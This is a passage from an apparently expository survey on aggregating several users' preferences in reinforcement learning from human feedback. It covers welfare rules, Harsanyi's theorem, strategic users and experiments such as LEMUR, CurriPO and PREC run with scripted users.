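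Unlike the mean and the product, the minimum rule may pick a gait that another dominates. It gives the same score to a gait worth 11 to both flatmates and a gait worth 15 to one flatmate and 11 to the other, so it may pick the first. Zhong and colleagues point out that a policy with the highest product is always on the Pareto front, because raising any user's value raises the product when all the values are positive.

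Chakraborty and colleagues published MaxMin-RLHF, an early method built on the minimum rule, in 2024. It learns a mixture of reward models for a language model's users, without labels for which group each user belongs to, and trains one policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

### What weighted sums miss

LEMUR trains every policy on a weighted sum of the users' rewards, so it can find only policies in the convex coverage set. Suppose three policies have returns to two users of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. At least one of the first two scores is always 0.5 or more, so the third policy never has the highest score.

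A coin toss between the first two policies gives each user 0.5 in expectation, which is better for both than a certain 0.4. More generally, *Servant of Many Masters* proves that if an agent may choose between policies by lottery at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. An agent that can randomise therefore loses nothing in expectation by considering only weighted sums. But maximising a weighted sum does not require it to toss the coin. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 0.5, and so does always giving everything to the first user.

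Whether the coin toss is fair depends on whether fairness concerns what users can expect or what they get. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, set out the two corresponding objectives for a welfare rule $W$ and a vector of returns $\mathbf G$:

$$W\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf G]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\big[W(\mathbf G)\big].$$

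The first objective applies the rule to the expected returns, and the second applies it to each outcome and then averages. Under the product rule, the coin toss scores 0.25 on the first objective and 0 on the second, because one user always gets nothing. The third policy, if its returns are certain, scores 0.16 on both. The coin toss is therefore better on the first objective, and the third policy is better on the second. The same is true under the minimum rule. Under the mean, the two objectives are identical.

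Peng and colleagues say that the first objective makes sense for a repeated decision. If the robot tosses a coin every morning, each flatmate gets their preferred gait on about half the days. But if the flatmates toss a coin once to decide which of two robots to buy, the loser lives with the result for years.

Planning is harder when each outcome has to be fair. In Peng and colleagues' example, a taxi with three time steps left can earn returns of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) for two neighbourhoods. To get (1, 1), it must serve a passenger in the first neighbourhood, drive to the second and serve one there. It must act differently in the first neighbourhood before and after that ride, so its policy has to depend on who has already benefited. If past returns are (0, 10), a future worth (10, 0) makes the product of the two totals 100, while one worth (1, 1) makes it only 11, although the second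 future looks fairer by itself.

Their algorithm therefore tracks each user's accumulated reward, rounded to a grid, along with the state and the time remaining. They prove that it comes close to the best expected welfare in a manageable time, but only for smooth welfare rules and a fixed number of users. The grid has one dimension per user, so it quickly becomes too large to handle as users are added. LEMUR's policies depend only on the current state, so they cannot compensate a user for earlier neglect.

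### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's defence of the weighted sum rests on a theorem. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for agents that follow policies. It has three conditions:

1. Each user's preferences between policies, and between lotteries over policies, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms for rational choice under risk.
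2. The agent's own preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every user is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.

The agent's value for any policy then has to be a weighted sum of the users' values plus a constant:

$$V(\pi) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j V_j(\pi).$$

The same weights apply to every policy and in every state, and they need not be positive. Pitis keeps the third condition weak so that an agent may count a sociopath's preference against an option. If the condition is strengthened to require that the agent prefer whatever some users prefer and no user opposes, all the weights are positive.

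Each kind of fairness in the coin-toss example breaks one of these conditions. Someone who applies the product rule to expected returns is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but prefers a coin toss between them to either. This violates the axioms, which require a lottery over two equally good options to be as good as each of them. Someone who applies the product rule to each outcome satisfies the axioms but breaks the third condition. Both users are indifferent between the coin toss and a certain 0.5 each, but the product is 0 for the coin toss and 0.25 for the certain option. Anyone who wants more fairness than a weighted sum allows must therefore reject either an axiom of rational choice for the agent or the principle that only the users' own preferences matter. Both rejections are defensible, but the second condition is easier to give up, since it is not obvious that a fair way of deciding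 between people must satisfy the axioms of rational choice for one person.

The theorem also requires the $V_j$ to represent users' choices between lotteries. Bradley-Terry rewards are inferred from how consistently users answer, so the theorem justifies a weighted sum of them only if consistency grows with the difference in utility in the way the formula assumes.

### Users who disagree about the facts

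Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to each policy's outcomes. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show what happens when people disagree about these probabilities. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each of them expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. An equal split would give each only 20, so both prefer the policy that depends on the color.

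A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out this bet, because the colour does not affect its choice. It always gives Alice the cake if her weight is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and always splits it in between. Desai and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must multiply each user's weight by the probability that user gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.1. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

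In a small simulation by Desai and colleagues, two users wanted a robot to reach different goals. The first user believed that the robot's moves always succeed, and the second believed that they fail 20% of the time. The robot first headed for the second user's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which the second user had thought only 17% likely, it turned towards the first user's goal. The second user then expected much less future reward. Desai and colleagues recognise that a user in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

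Both users welcome such a bet beforehand, but only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total value of 30 and the split produces 40. If red and green are actually equally likely, each user's expected value under the bet is 15. Pitis similarly objects that the result is worse for the group when the agent knows more than the users, and recommends reconciling the users' beliefs instead. That seems right for a household robot, which will soon know better than either flatmate how much noise its feet make. LEMUR in effect takes this approach, because it evaluates all the users' rewards on the robot's own experience.

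### Users who differ in patience

Fixed weights can also fail when users discount the future at different rates. Pitis's example concerns one person's wish to work and to play, but it applies equally to two users. Suppose that at every step a robot either plays with a child or works for a parent. The child gets 0.5 from each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The parent gets 0.3 from each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the total values of four plans are:

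| Plan | Child | Parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the robot applies the same weights again at the next step, it faces the same table and again decides to play once before working. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

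Pitis proves that this problem is general. If users' discount factors can differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and make the agent follow its own plans. The proof also assumes that the method handles any set of users and ignores none of them. The remedy is to multiply each user's weight by their own discount factor after every step. After one step, the child's weight is 0.5 and the parent's is 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so the robot starts working. The agent only has to remember one extra number per user.

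This makes the robot consistent but unfair to the child. After ten steps the child's weight is less than 0.3% of the parent's, although the child still wants to play as much as ever, because the first step's preferences determine everything that follows. Pitis sees this as a serious drawback and suggests letting the weights drift back towards their starting values. In a variant of the example in which preferences change over the first ten steps, one such compromise achieved 3.105 of the 3.200 available, measured by the first step's preferences.

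LEMUR uses one discount factor for everybody, so the inconsistency cannot arise. The designer has assumed that all users are equally patient, and comparisons of short clips would provide little evidence about whether that is true.

### Choosing with uncertain rewards

So far the rewards have been known exactly. When an agent has only estimates, searching for the policy with the highest estimated welfare favours policies whose value it happens to overestimate. Zhong and colleagues counter this with pessimistic optimisation. For each user, they construct a confidence set $\mathcal C_j$, the reward weights $\theta_j$ that remain plausible given that user's answers. They score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable combination of plausible rewards, and choose the policy with the best score:

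$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1\in \mathcal C_1,\dots,\theta_m\in \mathcal C_m} W\big(v_1(\pi;\theta_1),\dots,v_m(\pi;\theta_m)\big).$$

Suppose each flatmate's estimated reward is 9, give or take 1, for a familiar gait and 10, give or take 4, for an unfamiliar one. Under the product rule, the unfamiliar gait ranks higher with the plain estimates, by 100 to 81, but the familiar one ranks higher with the pessimistic scores, by $8 \times 8 = 64$ to $6 \times 6 = 36$.

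Assuming that users share a basis, Zhong and colleagues prove that with high probability the loss of welfare compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^*\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the earlier bound on the error in each user's reward model. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards, a policy's pessimistic score is never higher than its true welfare. The chosen policy's true welfare is therefore at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the pessimistic score of $\pi^*$. The loss is then at most the difference between the true welfare of $\pi^*$ and its pessimistic score.

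The coefficient $C^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the behaviour of the best policy. The data need not cover bad policies, since pessimism steers the agent away from behaviour with little data. But $C^*$ is the value for the user with the worst coverage, so one user who has never judged behaviour like the best policy's weakens the guarantee for everybody.

The same bound holds for the mean, the minimum and the geometric mean, so within this analysis a fairer rule needs no more data than the mean. A related but weaker guarantee is that no other policy can improve one user's value by more than a fraction $\tau$ while leaving everyone at least as well off. The bound on $\tau$ is larger by a factor of $m$, the number of users, so this guarantee means little for a thousand users. All these results compare the chosen policy only with deterministic policies, not randomized ones.

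Pessimism can also lead the robot to favor users whose rewards are less certain. Suppose the robot's estimated value is 10 for each of two users, with a margin of error of 1 for the first and 5 for the second. Their pessimistic values are 9 and 5, so under the minimum rule the robot concentrates on the second user, whose lower value may only reflect having answered fewer questions.

### Users who answer strategically

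Zhong and colleagues' guarantees assume that users answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives simple examples in which a user gains by lying. In a version with the flatmates, one cares only about speed and the other only about quiet. A steady gait scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for quiet, while a fast gait scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for quiet. The robot maximises the sum of the learned rewards.

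| | Steady gait | Fast gait |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the hurried flatmate | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the sleeper | 0.5 | 0 |
| True sum | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the hurried flatmate pretends to have | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum the robot computes | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If everyone answers honestly, the robot picks the steady gait. If the hurried flatmate pretends to dislike quiet as much as they like speed, the robot picks the fast gait, and that flatmate's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works under the minimum rule, where a user can claim that the steady gait is worth nothing to them and so appear to be the one it would leave worst off.

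A user can also exaggerate without reversing any preference, because a Bradley-Terry model fits a larger reward gap when choices are more consistent. In the earlier example, a flatmate who picks their preferred clip 95% of the time instead of 77% raises the fitted gap from 1.2 to 2.9. Separate reward models make this easier to exploit in one respect, since each user completely controls one entry of the reward vector.

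Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic user can reduce the welfare achieved by Zhong and colleagues' method almost to zero. Their construction uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose one gait is nearly worthless to everybody, but slightly better than the alternative for one user, and it comes with a flashing light. That user can pretend to care enormously about flashing lights, and the robot will choose that gait.

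A method is strategyproof if answering honestly is each user's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $m$ users, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/m$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof treats policies as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a deterministic voting rule with three or more possible winners is strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result. Suppose one of ten users gets 1 from option A and almost 1 from option B, while the other nine get almost nothing from A and 1 from B. If the first user dictates, they choose A, and the total is about 1 instead of 10. Choosing the dictator at random is also strategyproof, but it does just as badly in other cases.

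This is a worst case, and strategyproofness is a demanding standard. To profit from a lie, a user has to know roughly what the others want and how the system combines the rewards. Flatmates may well know what the others want, but one of a million chatbot users probably does not. Some researchers have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many applications.

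One method takes the median of users' weights on each feature instead of the mean. Suppose three users' weights on quiet are −1, 2 and 5. If the third user claims 100, the mean jumps from 2 to about 34, but the median stays at 2. The method combines this with pessimistic optimisation. Provably, the most a user can gain by lying shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per user, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of users and comparisons increase.

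Both results assume that the agent can adjust each feature independently of the others. If the robot could do this with speed and quiet, one gait would be both as fast and as quiet as possible, and the flatmates would have no conflict. The method therefore handles users who want opposite things from the same feature, but not trade-offs between features, such as the flatmates' trade-off between speed and quiet. The median also ignores how strong a minority's preferences are. If two thirds of users have a weight of −1 and one third have a weight of 10, the median is −1 however many users there are, although the mean is about 2.7.

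### One policy or a set

Zhong and colleagues' method produces one policy, so somebody has to choose the welfare rule before training. Adikari and colleagues' method produces a set of policies and leaves the choice until later. Giving each user their own policy, where possible, avoids most of the difficulties above. Nobody has to compare one user's utility with another's, and a user gains little by lying, because false answers mainly distort that user's own policy.

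A set of policies is also useful when users share a robot. The flatmates can see that moving from Sprint to Jog lowers one's reward by 6 and raises the other's by 4, and they can apply several welfare rules to the same policies without retraining. But they can choose only from the policies in the set. If the robot's options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), training on weighted sums produces only the first two. Both score 0 under the minimum rule, and the users never see the policy that would give each of them 0.4 every time.

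With more users, a vote could replace the welfare rule. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a jury of personalised reward models ranks a chatbot's candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. The vote uses only each user's ranking, so differences in scale do not affect it, but it also ignores strength of preference. The outcome can depend on the voting rule. Suppose seven residents share a robot, three of them prefer Dash, and the other four are split evenly between two almost identical quiet gaits. If each resident votes once, Dash wins with three votes. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest votes and transfers them to those voters' next choices, a quiet gait wins by four to three. Freedman mainly uses this rule because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers. A set of policies can also contain near-duplicates,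 as when six of LEMUR's weightings led to only three gaits.

Voting doesn't help two flatmates with opposite rankings, because every vote between two options ends in a tie. They could take turns, toss a coin or agree on a welfare rule, but LEMUR does not specify who decides. If the hurried flatmate bought the robot and controls its settings, the robot will sprint, no matter how accurately it has learned what the sleeper wants.

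## Simulation experiments with scripted users

In most experiments on this problem, the users are programs. A scripted user compares two clips of behaviour by computing the utility of each with a function the researchers wrote, then picking the clip with the higher utility. The agent sees only the answers. Because the researchers know the utility function, they can measure how well a trained policy serves each user and whether a reward model ranks behaviour as its user would, neither of which they can do with a person. Programs also answer thousands of questions at no cost, so it is practical to repeat a training run several times and see how much of a difference in results is due to chance.

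### LEMUR's tasks and competitors

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks with two scripted users each. Hopper is a one-legged jumping robot, Cheetah is a two-legged runner, and in the drawer task a robot arm has to push a drawer shut.

| Task | Reward components | First user's profile | Second user's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Progress, main engine, side engines, landing | 0.6 on progress, 0.3 on the main engine, 0.05 on each of the others | 0.6 on progress, 0.3 on the side engines, 0.05 on each of the others |
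| Hopper | Speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Cheetah | Speed, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Drawer | Progress, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

According to the paper, the two users' largest weights fall on different components, so no policy can be best for both. This is true of the weights in three tasks, but both lunar lander users give the most weight to progress towards the pad.

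The experiments compared LEMUR with five other methods. Two train a single policy. One of these fits a pooled reward model to all users' answers, and the other fits separate reward models, as LEMUR does, but maximises their mean. The other three methods come from earlier work. A reference agent, the "oracle", used LEMUR's training method on the users' true utilities and so indicates what was achievable.

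*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of the three, learns each user's reward from demonstrations and uses comparisons only to decide how much each reward should count, whereas LEMUR uses comparisons only to learn the rewards. MORAL keeps a probability distribution over the weights, trains one policy on the average weights, and picks the pair of runs whose comparison should rule out the most remaining possibilities. It also divides each learned reward by the return of a policy that imitates that user's demonstrations. This is another way to put users on a common scale, and it assumes that everyone gains equally from getting their own way.

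Peschl and colleagues tested their method on small grids. In one, the agent could either guide six lost people to safety or stand by a fire extinguisher, which was its official job. It learned the value of saving people from 50 scripted demonstrations. After 10 comparisons it reliably saved everyone, and after 25 it also spent about as much time at the extinguisher as the scripted user wanted. In a larger grid with parcels to deliver, people to help and tiles to clean, the scripted user judged runs by how closely the proportions of the three matched a target. If the target is equal shares, this user prefers one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to five deliveries, four people helped and four tiles cleaned. Few people would share that preference, so a convenient formula can easily produce an unrealistic scripted user.

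The second method, PbMORL, fits one vector-valued reward model to answers given under stated weights. Mu and colleagues designed it for one user, so Adikari and colleagues pooled both users' answers. The third, FPbRL, learns a vector of rewards and trains one policy on a generalised Gini rule.

### How the scoring treats a set of policies

For each user, Adikari and colleagues record the best true return that any policy in the set achieved in recent episodes, and average this over five training runs. By this measure, LEMUR came closest to the oracle for both users on every task. The two single-policy baselines had poor returns that stayed flat. MORAL improved early on the lander and Hopper, but its returns on Hopper later fell. PbMORL learned steadily but mostly trailed LEMUR. FPbRL got reasonable returns on the drawer task without closing the drawer, and made no progress on the other tasks.

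The two users' scores can come from different policies. This suits users who can each have their own policy, but it favours any method that trains several. In the earlier gait example, Dash was worth 8.4 to the hurried flatmate and Creep was worth 7.8 to the sleeper, while Trot was worth 6.8 and 6.2 respectively. A method that had learned only Dash and Creep would score 8.4 and 7.8, and would appear to beat Trot for both flatmates. But if they share one robot, neither Dash nor Creep comes close to giving them both those scores.

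### Why the single-policy baselines failed

Adikari and colleagues take the flat curves as support for their hypothesis that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. The failure of the baseline that averages separate reward models is hard to explain this way. That baseline uses the same kind of reward model as LEMUR, trained on the same number of answers, and on Cheetah it weights speed and effort equally. Two of LEMUR's six policies start with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, one favouring speed and the other effort, so they are trained to maximise almost the same reward as the baseline.

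LEMUR's score could be high even if those two middle policies failed, since each user's best return may come from the policies at the ends of the range. But another experiment in the paper rules this out as a general explanation. Adikari and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with a Gini rule, so that all six policies maximised one combined reward, and the results on Cheetah were about as good as before. Combining the users' rewards in advance evidently does little harm when the rest of LEMUR is kept.

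That machinery is the most obvious possible explanation for the single-policy baselines' flat curves. When Adikari and colleagues removed parts of LEMUR one at a time on Cheetah, performance fell most when each policy had its own replay buffer instead of a shared one. Leaving stored rewards out of date reduced performance only slightly. Skipping the early exploration sped up the first phase of training but lowered final returns. The single-policy baselines can't get experience or parameters from other policies. This isn't a full explanation, though, because a lone policy has the entire budget of experience to itself, and lone policies trained on one user's learned reward did learn to run. The flat curves are still not fully explained, and they are weak evidence about whether to keep users' rewards separate. A better test would train six policies with a shared buffer on the mean reward.

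FPbRL and MORAL may also have failed for other reasons. FPbRL used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, on the three tasks with continuous actions, and LEMUR learned far more slowly when Adikari and colleagues switched it to PPO. MORAL used the better optimiser, but its rewards were frozen after the demonstrations, and Adikari and colleagues attribute its decline on Hopper to this. In their reimplementation, those rewards also depend only on the state. Effort depends on the action, so the rewards could reflect it only indirectly, on tasks where effort was half of what the users disagreed about.

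### The closest test of pooling

PbMORL is the fairest comparison, because it also trains six policies and, except on the lander, uses the same optimiser as LEMUR. Adikari and colleagues compare the two by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed poor reference point. A set scores well if its policies are good and spread out. The gaits Dash (10, 2), Trot (7, 6) and Creep (3, 9) have a hypervolume of 57 when measured from (0, 0), and removing Trot reduces it to 41.

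They also checked the reward models directly by measuring how well each model's ranking of individual steps agreed with the true utilities (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They report these results for three of the tasks.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Rank agreement, LEMUR | Rank agreement, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 | – | – |
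| Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Drawer | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

LEMUR clearly outperformed PbMORL on Hopper, where its hypervolume was 62% larger. On the other three tasks the difference was within one standard deviation, and PbMORL had the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's policies were more evenly spaced on all four tasks, but clearly so only on Hopper. On the drawer task, LEMUR's reward models were much more accurate on individual steps, but its set of policies was no better. On Hopper, FPbRL's model ranked single steps worse than LEMUR's (0.65) but still ranked whole runs slightly better (0.93 against 0.86).

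Adikari and colleagues attribute PbMORL's weaker results to a pooled model having to average over conflicting labels, but it shouldn't have to if every answer comes with the weights that produced it. Suppose the hurried flatmate prefers the fast clip under weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quiet, and the sleeper prefers the quiet clip under 0.2 and 0.8. One model of speed and quiet can explain both answers. A pooled model that knows the weights should therefore match or beat separate models, since it learns from twice as many answers. The labels conflict only if users answered under weights other than the ones recorded, and one of the paper's two descriptions of the labelling implies that they did. The gap on Hopper may therefore reflect a mismatch in the data given to PbMORL, so it can't be taken as a measure of how much pooling ordinarily hurts performance.

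On Cheetah, LEMUR did much better on one other measure. Adikari and colleagues picked the best compromise in each set by the Gini rule, which puts two thirds of the weight on the worse-off user, and it scored 4886 ± 412 for LEMUR and 3313 ± 929 for PbMORL. The two hypervolumes were nearly equal, so PbMORL presumably covered the range of trade-offs about as well overall but lacked a good policy in this region. The measure has less to do with fairness than it seems, because the second user puts less weight on speed, the larger component, and so is always the worse-off user when the robot runs forwards. The Gini rule therefore reduces to fixed weights of 0.47 on speed and 0.53 on effort, and the result could change if effort were measured in different units.

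### More noise, more users and more conflict

The remaining tests vary the conditions, mostly on Cheetah. Learning got better and faster as the number of comparisons per user rose from 260 to 5,200. With the number fixed at 300, clips of 50 steps led to better final returns than clips of 35 steps or a single step, perhaps because a longer clip gives more context. Asking about pairs for which the reward models' predictions were uncertain helped only slightly. When the researchers flipped up to 15% of the answers at random, LEMUR still performed reasonably and degraded less than PbMORL.

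LEMUR also stayed close to the oracle with three and four users. This is a fairly easy test because a third or fourth Cheetah user only adds another mixture of the same two components, speed and effort.

Adikari and colleagues increased the conflict between users by moving the Cheetah profiles from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and then to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). LEMUR achieved over 90% of the oracle's return each time, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On Hopper it achieved 81–87% at the standard level of conflict and 86–97% with a more extreme second user.

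The profiles probably overstate how much the Cheetah users disagree. The evidence is in a different experiment, in which Adikari and colleagues tried a shortcut for finding compromises. They trained one policy per user and then averaged the parameters of the two networks. This can work for language models that start from the same pretrained network. Here it failed badly:

| Share of the second user's network | First user's return | Second user's return |
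|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The two columns rise and fall together. Each return is a known mixture of speed and effort, so solving a pair of equations gives the two components. The 20% policy earned about 4,025 for speed and −208 for effort, and the 50% policy earned about 1,463 and −146. Speed dominates both users' utilities because the simulator measures speed in thousands and effort in hundreds. Even a user with the most extreme profile, 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on effort, would value the faster policy at 215 and the slower at 15. These are two clumsy policies, though, and good gaits may involve a sharper trade-off. The difference in scale may also explain why PbMORL's pooled model did as well as LEMUR's on this task.

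### Accurate reward models that are hard to optimise

In Mu and colleagues' original experiments, which used one scripted user, PbMORL sometimes beat an oracle that had the same optimiser and the true rewards. The two performed about equally on a submarine game about trading time against treasure. PbMORL got higher average utility on a simulated energy store, and both higher average utility and higher hypervolume on a three-lane highway. Because the true rewards determine the score, the oracle must have failed to optimise them fully. Its performance on the highway rose, dropped sharply and recovered only slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that it first learned to drive fast and then had to learn not to crash. A learned reward can evidently be easier to optimise than the true one, and presumably it can also be harder.

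With many users, some will have rewards that are harder to optimise than others. The theory in the earlier sections is mostly about which policy is best under the learned rewards, and it assumes that the agent can find that policy. In an August 2026 paper on this problem, Kim and Choi argue that a user can have an accurate reward model and still get a bad policy, because training never reaches the behaviour that the model rewards.

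Their scripted users each want a particular style of movement. A user's satisfaction at each step is close to 1 if the robot moves as that user likes, and falls towards 0 as it departs from this:

$$g_u(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{b_u}\left\lVert \frac{d-c_u}{\eta_u} \right\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $d$ describes the behaviour, such as speed, $c_u$ is the user's target, and $\eta_u$ and $b_u$ set how tolerant the user is. If the target speed is 5 and both tolerances equal 1, a robot at speed 4 gives a satisfaction of 0.37, and one at speed 3 gives 0.02. At speed 1, satisfaction is about 0.0000001 and moving a little faster makes no noticeable difference, so a robot that starts from nothing gets almost no signal that it should speed up. A robot that has already learned to run at speed 4 for another user gets a much clearer signal.

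Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses this. It fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons and then trains policies in an order that it works out as it goes:

1. It runs every policy saved so far for a few episodes and scores the behaviour with each user's reward model, as a percentile of a shared pool of clips.
2. It sets aside users for whom no saved policy reaches the 60th percentile, because they are still out of reach.
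3. Among the rest, it picks the user whose best saved policy scores lowest. It starts from that policy and trains for 400,000 steps on that user's reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point.
4. It saves the new policy and repeats, until every user has a policy at the 90th percentile or the budget runs out.

CurriPO can return to a user it has trained for if a newer policy is a better starting point. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model ranks highest. The main baseline trains a policy for each user from the same starting point, using the same reward models. All of the reward models predicted at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly. The table gives the users' average true satisfaction.

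| | 12 users, separate runs | 12 users, CurriPO | 100 users, separate runs | 100 users, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | 0.341 | 0.514 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| Cheetah, speed and energy | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.250 | 0.355 | 0.309 | 0.415 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.175 | 0.328 | 0.142 | 0.280 |
| Training time (hours) | 2.6 | 1.1 | 22 | 1.6 |

CurriPO also beat four other baselines on every task. One of these baselines adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and two learn policies from comparisons without a reward model. CurriPO kept its lead when the scripted users made several kinds of mistake. Going from 12 to 100 users barely increased its training time, because training stops once every user has a good enough policy. The budget allows at most 24 rounds of training, so 100 users with 100 reward models share at most 25 policies.

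The worst-served users gained most. On the Cheetah speed task with 12 users, the lowest satisfaction of any user was 0.018 with separate runs and 0.348 with CurriPO. More training didn't help such users. For the user with a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 when Kim and Choi lengthened the separate run from 0.4 to 3.2 million steps. CurriPO reached 0.445 for this user, but only 0.128 when they shuffled the order of the intermediate users. Starting from other users' policies therefore helps, but the order matters a great deal.

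Kim and Choi also ran a control that LEMUR's main comparison lacks, letting every baseline user choose from all the policies the baseline had trained for any user. On the two tasks in the first and last rows of the table, with 12 users, this raised the separate runs from 0.341 to 0.364 and from 0.175 to 0.185, so the wider choice of policies alone explains little of CurriPO's lead.

The size of the effect may depend on the optimiser. Both CurriPO and the separate runs use PPO, which was far slower than soft actor-critic in Adikari and colleagues' tests on a similar robot. A stronger algorithm might learn to serve some of the neglected users unaided. Even at best, satisfaction was only about half of the maximum. But the general point looks right, and it matters for anyone who checks a system by testing its reward models, because a model can predict nine in ten of a user's answers even when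 the robot hardly serves that user.

### Thirty users and a handful of policies

CurriPO reduces training but still needs enough answers from every user to fit that user's model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also reduce the number of answers needed by serving $N$ users with $K$ reward models and $K$ policies. They do this partly because of regulation. In the United States, medical exoskeletons that help people walk need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a manufacturer can't realistically do this for a different learned policy in every device.

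The method, PREC, first trains a network on everybody's recorded movements to predict how the robot's state will change, which needs no feedback from users. It then groups users and fits a reward model to each group by the alternating procedure described earlier, except that a user's answers count fully towards their own group's model and 5% towards every other model. This is meant to keep a small group's model from fitting its members' quirks. Users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two. Such labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack, but only if everyone means the same thing by "good". The scripted users do, because the program labels a clip good whenever its score exceeds 0.5.

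The experiments used 30 scripted users and four simulated robots, and tested versions of the method with two, three or five groups. Each user gave 50 or 100 labels. On every robot, the versions with three and five groups beat a single pooled model, separate models and three other methods, as measured by users' average utility, the geometric mean of their utilities and the average utility of the worst-off 30%. This largely held when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

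Separate models do worse here because 50 labels are too few to train one person's model. With five equal groups, each group's model would learn from 300 labels. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user on Hopper, grouping did much better than separate models at 10 to 50 labels. At 500, separate models had the highest average and geometric mean, as the theory of grouping users predicts. The crossover point shouldn't be taken as a general figure. Part of PREC's lead probably comes from the pretrained network, since replacing it with an ordinary one lowered average utility on Hopper from 0.766 to 0.643.

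Less expectedly, the pooled model matched or nearly matched the best method for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its results for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop to the growing number of conflicting labels. Another possibility is that a poorly trained pooled model produces bland behaviour that offends nobody, and becomes worse for the minority as it learns what the majority wants.

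### Preferences that the scripts leave out

Mu and colleagues' proofs assume that a user's preference between two clips never changes and never forms a cycle. Scripted users meet these conditions automatically. Researchers usually make these users err at random, independently on each answer, and such errors average out as answers accumulate. Kim and Choi's simulated users are more lifelike because they pay more attention to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, and call close pairs equal. But each still has one fixed utility. A person has no fixed utility to recover if they grow tired of a robot's noise over a month or learn from the clips what it can do.

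None of these scripted users lies either, so the experiments don't test the theory's warnings about strategic answers. Researchers could easily do so in LEMUR's Cheetah task by having the first user answer as if it cared only about speed and measuring how much the second user loses. The loss might be small when each user picks a policy from the set and larger when both must share one.

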